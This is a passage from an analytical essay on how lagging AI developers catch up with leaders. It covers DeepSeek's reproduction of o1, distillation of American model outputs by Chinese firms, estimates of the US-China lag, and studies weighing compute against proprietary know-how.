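A laggard can download such software, but it needs a large cluster to learn what the software doesn't teach. Jiang (2024), which describes the training system of the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that many difficult stability problems appear only at large scale. A team with 100 GPUs may therefore never encounter the faults it would have to fix on 10,000. This makes compute a complementary input for learning as well as for training.

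### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI disclosed far less about o1, its first reasoning model, than it had about GPT-3. It released a preview of the model on 12 September 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 did better than people with PhDs on a test of physics, biology and chemistry.

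In the announcement, OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI also published charts showing that o1 became more accurate with more training and more time to think. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, 2024), a talk by three of o1's developers, described how the model breaks problems into steps and corrects errors. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the method of scoring attempts or the amount of compute, so competitors learned what to aim for but little about how to achieve it.

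OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought and showed users only summaries, giving competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took that reason to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other developers from training their models on o1's reasoning.

### How DeepSeek built R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while OpenAI had reported 74 percent for o1. Although this is only one exam, it shows that DeepSeek had reproduced the main result. As with GPT-3, the real lag was longer than the interval between announcements, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

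DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. It started from its existing language model, V3, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The training algorithm, called GRPO, makes the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

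where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts at that problem. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so the problems have to be of suitable difficulty.

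The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which saved its readers from repeating them. DeepSeek did not release its training data, so other developers still had to collect their own problems to train on.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and training o1 took $4 \times 10^{25}$, ten times as many. Epoch calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". For that figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. DeepSeek probably used less compute than OpenAI, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the difference was threefold or tenfold. Neither figure includes the experiments before the final run.

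### What DeepSeek already knew

DeepSeek had most of what it needed before OpenAI announced o1. It had published GRPO seven months earlier, in February 2024, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. It had also developed a more efficient way for models to keep track of long texts, which is useful when a model writes thousands of words before answering. Its engineers had already trained large models on the company's own cluster. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, DeepSeek's own research let it use very little outside information. R1 came four months after the o1 announcement, but its development took eleven months if counted from the GRPO paper.

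DeepSeek hired many of its researchers straight from Chinese universities, whereas Samsung had recruited engineers from the United States. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, so DeepSeek would have struggled to bring many back. By 2024, China could train people who could work near the frontier, which Korea could not yet do on any scale in 1983.

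### The near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2

A small academic team did something similar in biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods, but it described the system only in outline. Within about seven months, academics led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which used the same general approach. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day as theirs, in July 2021, so they could not have copied the details from it.

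Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90 percent. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, running on 64 GPUs for four weeks. A university could afford that much compute, but GPT-3 took about 200 times as much as RoseTTAFold. Baker's laboratory had also been working on protein structure for more than twenty years.

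### Why the copies came so quickly

Proof that a technology works can change what a capable laggard decides to do. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, and that knowing about it sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Cottier thinks both laboratories already had the staff, data and compute for a similar model but had not realised how useful it would be. The bombing of Hiroshima had a similar effect on the Soviet bomb project. Knowing about GPT-3 helped EleutherAI much less, because it already believed in large models but lacked the means to train one of that size.

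Some of the apparent speed comes from work that had started earlier. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun building larger language models soon after he joined in October 2019, although GPT-3 gave the project a push. Counting from then, Gopher took about 14 months rather than seven. Similarly, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, Anthropic's models were already producing some hidden "thinking" text before o1 appeared, though OpenAI took the idea much further. Epoch AI also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have done most of the work.

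Published details and shared software saved less than one might expect, at least for strong teams. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves 8 percent of the compute needed to replicate it. A lack of open-source training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI by two months. Shared software still mattered, because Meta, EleutherAI and several others built on Megatron-LM, a large-scale training program released by the chip company NVIDIA. Meta's shorter delay also fits the idea that skilled engineers can work out missing details themselves. However, these estimates cover one kind of model, and a new method like o1's leaves more to work out.

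Laggards can also train their models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation cannot explain RoseTTAFold, because its developers had no access to AlphaFold 2. DeepSeek may have learned something from the answers of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had hidden the models' reasoning, which would have been most useful. Epoch AI also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

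For DeepSeek, the most likely explanation is that o1 confirmed an approach its researchers were already equipped to pursue. The confirmation was valuable because the new method sped up progress across the field. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A developer that had failed to reproduce the method would have fallen further behind every year.

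### Ideas that flow back to the leader

Leaders can learn from laggards too. In March 2022 DeepMind, which had followed OpenAI into large language models, published a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. OpenAI could read about it for free. By Cottier's estimate, a developer using this rule could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

The same is true of DeepSeek's papers. Epoch AI points out that large AI companies still follow the published literature and can copy smaller rivals as easily as smaller rivals copy them, especially when the smaller company releases its model. It is hard to tell how much the leading American companies have taken from DeepSeek, because they now publish little about their own training. But a method that doubles what each GPU can do helps both sides equally, so a company with ten times the compute can keep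 its tenfold advantage.

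## Chinese AI developers and American model outputs in 2026

Users of an American AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT can save its answers, though they cannot see its weights. A developer can collect millions of these answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. American companies and officials say that Chinese developers do this on a huge scale and that it explains much of their rapid progress. To judge how much distillation helps them, one first has to know how far they are behind American developers.

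### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

The lag of any single model is less certain than that average. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index, a score OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the DeepSeek model is 141.0 to 147.2. Its American equivalent would be Grok 4 at the top of that range, which would make the lag less than five months, and o3-mini at the bottom, which would make it at least ten. Companies also release models only every few weeks or months, as scaling01 points out, so the measured lag moves in jumps.

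The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones, but it did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report, except in mathematics. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that the agency probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

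Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap was shrinking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched American models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's figures cover only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. That doesn't fully explain why AISI and CAISI disagree, because cybersecurity was one of the fields in which CAISI found V4 Pro weakest. The British and American governments later assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and put it about six months behind on cyber tasks, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

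Some accounts describe a smaller gap. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index Report suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage, while David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke of a lead of six to nine months. The Stanford conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, whatever the public impression.

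In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese developers' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months. The projection starts from a September estimate of three to six months and assumes that tighter American restrictions will slow Chinese developers. The same article says that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, but that a recent change to the index's method had lowered Chinese scores. It also cites an Epoch AI comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that gave a lag of six to seven months, no more than the long-run average.

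Nearly all these figures date models by their public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months to the lag. A true lag of about nine months is plausible, though outsiders can't check when a company finished a model.

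### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that answers is the teacher, and the model that learns is the student. The developer of the student usually works in four steps:

1. It collects prompts that exercise the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It has the teacher answer them, if possible with the working shown.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
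4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p\,(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the teacher's answer, and $p$ is the probability that the student gives to that token. The sum falls as the student comes to expect what the teacher wrote.

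Distillation takes less computing than reinforcement learning because the student model gets a correction at every token. A worked solution of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 small corrections, whereas DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 supplied one score for each whole attempt. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer that distils their models gets some of the results of that computing without repeating it.

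Distillation transfers skills from a teacher model to a student model. The student may learn to write code as the teacher does, but its developer learns little about the teacher's training data, algorithms or failed experiments.

Developers use distillation openly for many purposes. For example, companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to develop its open model Olmo 3, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The dispute is about developers that distil a competitor's model without permission.

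### What distillation yields

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 as the teacher for several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on three tests: AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Size here means active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

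| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH, but its AIME score is nearly two thirds lower than the teacher's. Someone who tested it only on MATH would think that distillation had transferred almost all of the teacher's ability.

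Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely between tests. Epoch AI estimates that a developer without a teacher model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA Diamond, but hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, Epoch AI distrusts them and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other techniques, so distillation reduced the data needed by at most sixfold in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and in direct comparisons people preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time. Savings in data and model size do not convert neatly into savings in compute.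 Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but not tenfold.

Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, which DeepSeek's set divided into 800,000 examples averaging about 5,000 tokens each. A developer can get that much text from a rival's model without an enormous number of requests. But distilled models may be tuned to particular tests, and they tend to be worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.

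### Why developers still need reinforcement learning

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that developers mostly use distilled answers as "cold-start" data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come afterwards. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other companies' models, so he knows the practice at first hand and has a reason to understate its importance.

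Cold-start data helps because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on. A model that fails every attempt at a problem may succeed once or twice after training on a teacher model's solutions, and reinforcement learning can then reinforce those successes. The model also starts to learn from its own mistakes, which the teacher's solutions don't contain.

The developer of the student model therefore still has to build its own practice problems and automatic scoring, and pay for the compute. Large-scale distillation itself also takes substantial compute, as Anthropic acknowledged in a report cited by IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new American model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, during which the leader would keep advancing.

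### The alleged campaigns

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in February 2026, and the White House did the same in April, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. In the most detailed report, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 accounts that LawAI describes as fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what distilling R1 required.

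Anthropic's September figures were much higher, at more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies in five months. Alibaba alone exchanged 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba concentrated on software engineering and other long tasks. The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection or both. The totals also don't show how many messages were useful for training.

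American agencies similarly accused Chinese companies in September of aggressively distilling American models on an industrial scale. The White House has also said that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3 on data taken illicitly from American laboratories.

These accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. In a post about 2028, Anthropic also argues for tighter controls on chips and attributes China's near-frontier models to talent, loopholes in those controls and distillation. The US government is in a wider dispute with China over trade and chips. The main evidence for the figures is the companies' own records, which outsiders can't inspect.

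Reuters found more independent evidence in over 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The November report, which the Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies automating the process, and specialist staff preparing the results for training. Chinese authors wrote these documents for their own purposes, so they are good evidence that the practice is common and that the Chinese government encourages it. But they mostly concern small, cheap models for industry and don't confirm Anthropic's figures for the leading developers. Chinese models also sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which is consistent with distillation, but they could also have learned this from the many American chatbot answers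 online.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls distillation a widely accepted technique and treats the American campaign as politics. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation accounts for their progress.

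Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, cites Elon Musk's statement in court that distilling other companies' models is "standard practice", and Qian's view that it is probably an exaggeration to suppose that everyone in China who reaches Claude through a reseller is distilling it. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, treats the practice as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service, which is a contractual matter. The legality and fairness of the practice do not affect how much a student model learns.

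Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, doubts that the campaigns had a uniformly large effect. He writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is rather benign and uses a strong model to clean up and refine existing data. He judges the effect of the uses listed in Anthropic's February report "very mixed", but accepts that a concentrated effort in one area can produce large gains and that some use may have gone undetected. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee on China that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

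### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most explicit estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both describe its calculation. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, IFP estimates that this advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and Qwen to estimate that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch AI measures.

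80,000 Hours says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures fit together if every doubling of the compute ratio $R$ adds the same number of months:

$$\text{lead} = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16}$$

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and a fourfold increase in chips is worth 6.5 months. The fourfold figure also agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, but the agreement is limited confirmation because both estimates draw on the R1 experiments.

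The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of 10. The table shows the formula's result for each ratio, minus the observed lag of seven months.

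| Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Left for distillation and everything else to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 (Federal Reserve) | 8 months | 1 month |
| 10 (Astral Codex Ten) | 11 months | 4 months |
| 16 (IFP) | 13 months | 6 months |

IFP's comparison between leading developers is more relevant than the Federal Reserve's national totals because a company trains on its own chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two are start-ups, though, and the ratio for a large company like Alibaba is probably smaller. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at five times China's but predicts a US lead of only three to six months, partly because each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses.

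The conversion from compute to months is just as uncertain. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, leaving much more to attribute to distillation. Individual models vary even more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the index. The Grok figure is speculative, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI used its compute inefficiently, but such cases show that capability follows compute only loosely.

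IFP also attributes nearly all of the difference between the expected lead and the observed lag to distillation. Chinese developers have other ways to catch up, including published research, methods that American companies have already shown to work, and their own inventions. ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for all the benefits of following closely behind a leader. For instance, American developers pay a premium for new training datasets and practice environments, which the sellers offer more widely and at far lower prices a few months later.

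ChinaTalk therefore thinks that drafting shortens China's lag by somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. But IFP's figures leave little room for other channels. If compute alone gives the United States a lead of 13 months and the observed lag is seven, all of China's offsetting advantages together account for six months. Either distillation accounts for less than 6.5 months or the lead from compute is longer than 13. If hidden American models make the true lag nine months, the offsetting advantages account for only four.

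ChinaTalk dismisses the possibility that Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently. It cites Epoch AI's argument that developers with more compute can run more experiments and should find improvements at least as fast. That seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out a Chinese advantage in efficiency.

Beren says Chinese developers distil American model outputs mainly because it is much cheaper than paying people to write training data, and that China has plenty of experts who could write it. If so, losing access to those outputs would raise developers' costs and slow them down somewhat, but they would not lose everything they now gain from distillation.

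Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, another Washington think tank, starts from a lag of three to six months and estimates that it could almost double without distillation. His estimate is proportionally the same as IFP's but smaller in months. Given the other channels and the possible substitutes, distillation probably shortens the leading Chinese developers' lag by three to six months, and IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

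### What happens if the leader slows down or shuts the door

ChinaTalk extends IFP's estimate to consider how a slowdown by American developers would affect Chinese AI. If American developers delayed each new model's release by an extra six months, Chinese developers would have no new models to learn from during that time. If drafting is worth about six months, the delay might therefore hardly change the balance between the two sides. If American developers instead gave up half of their compute, IFP's conversion implies that their lead from compute would fall from 13 months to just under 10. These calculations are at least as uncertain as IFP's figures, but they illustrate how much a laggard's speed can depend on the leader's.

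In the Nelson-Phelps model, access to the leader's outputs works like a higher catch-up rate, but only while the access lasts. The Soviet experts in Chinese steel plants left behind people who could train others and adopt new methods. But a collection of Claude's answers becomes less useful as frontier models improve, so a Chinese developer needs new answers from each new model.

American companies have been trying to cut off Chinese developers' supply of model outputs. The developers reach restricted models through resellers and large numbers of accounts. The companies look for suspicious patterns of use and hide most of their models' reasoning. Anthropic says its new measures have so far reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects programming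 less well than some other skills, because a customer who asks for a program has to receive it, and anyone can test whether it works.

### Whether imitation can lead to overtaking

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has reportedly chosen to stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division to distil only the company's own models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude's existing abilities could keep narrowing the gap but was unlikely ever to put ByteDance ahead. The Information gave another possible reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

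Zhang's argument is sound for distillation by itself. A student model can't learn from a teacher model's outputs until the leading developer has built the teacher, and Chinese developers usually release equivalent models four to six months after an American launch. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work.

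But companies that begin by imitating can still overtake the leaders. Samsung started with a purchased design for its 64K memory chip and led the world nine years later, because its engineers learned to develop the next generations themselves. DeepSeek also does original research that other companies use. Distillation holds a developer back if it replaces such research, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect, but may help if it frees chips and staff for research. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories, short of chips and good data, distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast".

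ByteDance's decision could eventually show how much distillation matters, if its models keep pace with those of Chinese competitors that continue to distil. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance is much richer than most of them. The restrictions of late 2026 are no better as a test. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the new defences against distillation, while Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips. If the lag grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from reduced access to American model outputs and how much from having less compute.

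## What frontier AI know-how consists of and what limits its use

Distillation gives a laggard only a model's answers. A willing leader could also share the model itself, the code and data behind it, and some of the people who built it.

### What a leading AI developer could share

| What the leader shares | What the recipient can do with it | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe: the model's design, settings, mix of data and stages of training | Skip much of the trial and error in planning its own model | Compute, data and engineers who can keep a large run going |
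| Code | Start training across thousands of chips sooner | Similar chips, or time to adapt the code |
| Data and practice environments (tasks with automatic scoring, used in reinforcement learning) | Teach its own model the same skills | Compute, and harder tasks for the model after that |
| Model weights | Use and adapt the leader's model immediately | Chips to run it on |
| Experienced people | Get answers to questions, diagnose failures and choose between ideas | Compute for their experiments |

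A recipient that gets a model's weights closes the gap for that model immediately. It can also copy the weights as often as it likes, whereas Soviet factories had to build every Tu-4. But its engineers can't tell from the weights which data the leader used, which experiments failed or what the leader would do differently next time. When the leader releases a better model, the recipient is behind again. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training were in a similar position, but their machines lasted about twenty years, while a frontier model is out of date within months.

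Anthropic evidently thinks written know-how alone would help its rivals. In the autumn of 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data for 11 weeks to find out how fast its research was going. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

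METR had seen records of how much Anthropic had gained from better algorithms, data and chip use. Although the full report was only about 100 pages long and was not a training manual, a rival could learn from such records where to look for similar gains. McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to go public, so it had reasons to redact freely.

### Compute and "secret sauce"

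If the leaders owed their position mainly to secret methods, sharing those methods would close most of the gap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. For performance they used MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for guessing. They then fitted the equation

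$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ is its compute. The term $\delta_t$ is what every developer gained by releasing a model later, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of developer $j$ (the "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which makes a gain from 90 to 95 percent count for more than one from 50 to 55.

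Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 percent to 69. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 therefore turns it into an equivalent amount of compute:

$$M = 10^{\,\text{effect}/0.79}$$

Shared progress between the first and last thirds of the period was 0.69, so $M$ is about 7.5. A developer in late 2024 could match an early-2023 score with 7.5 times less compute.

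The table breaks down two improvements by source, in log-odds. The first is from the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is between the first model to score 15 percent and the smallest later model to do so, among major developers.

| Source | Best model: score rises from 30% to 85% | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
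| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew almost 5,000-fold and outweighed all other factors. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

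Developers also differ greatly in efficiency. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which had the highest estimates, got about 61 times as much from their compute as the typical small developer, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within a single major developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The 61-fold difference does not measure what a laggard would gain from a leader's secrets, and a comparison of OpenAI with DeepSeek is more relevant. The published coefficients imply that OpenAI used its compute four to five times as efficiently as DeepSeek, but the margin of error is so large that the true difference could be zero. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise, so the study measures secret sauce least precisely at the companies with the most advanced models.

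This is partly because those companies don't publish their compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they call these estimates very uncertain. Leaving out those models did not change the main pattern, but it also removed most of the frontier. The estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high, since the published coefficients imply that the model was about four times less efficient than expected. However, gaps of that size are common in the data. Even if the model's true compute was a tenth of the estimate, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

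The study also relies mainly on one test, although a mathematics test gave a similar share for compute at the frontier, 73 to 75 percent. It leaves out reasoning models, and Mertens and colleagues report that progress at the frontier depended less on scale when they included the ten they had. Developers have also changed how they use compute since then. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would fall from 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026. Parameters times tokens is a good measure of pretraining but leaves out most of the later uses of compute.

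Compute and know-how are also hard to separate, because a developer needs know-how to use a lot of compute. Meta's engineers had GPT-3's published settings and 1,000 GPUs and still struggled to keep their training run going. In the regression, the skill needed to train with 5,000 times as much compute shows up as part of compute's effect. So the 88 percent figure doesn't mean a laggard with enough chips would get 88 percent of the way on its own. It is better evidence that a laggard with the recipe but few chips would fall well short.

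### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods are also worth less to a developer with less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which saves more compute the larger the training run. A simple formula shows why this matters for sharing. Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one at compute $C_0$, and above that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of

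$$\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{k}$$

If $k$ is 0.2, a leader training with 10,000 times $C_0$ gets a 6.3-fold saving, while a laggard with a tenth of that compute gets a fourfold saving. If both adopt the method, the leader's tenfold advantage in compute becomes a 16-fold advantage in effective compute. The laggard still gains a lot from being told about the method. It probably could not have found the method alone, because the method would have looked useless in a small experiment near $C_0$.

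Whether the gap ever closes can depend on how people measure it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose compute budget stays fixed with one whose budget keeps growing exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows by a factor of $a$ a year for the first and a larger factor $b$ for the second. If $P$ is performance, the gap disappears in the long run when

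$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

The gap eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, since both developers end up near that maximum. If a measure has no maximum, the gap disappears only when $P$ grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which itself grows extremely slowly. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right, so she eventually sees little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so for him the expensive model's advantage keeps growing.

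This theory is about the long run and gives no dates. Chinese developers' budgets are also growing, so they are better placed than the fixed-budget developer. But after a transfer of know-how, a laggard could match the leader on tests where both score near the maximum and still be far behind on long tasks.

### Finding new methods with fewer chips

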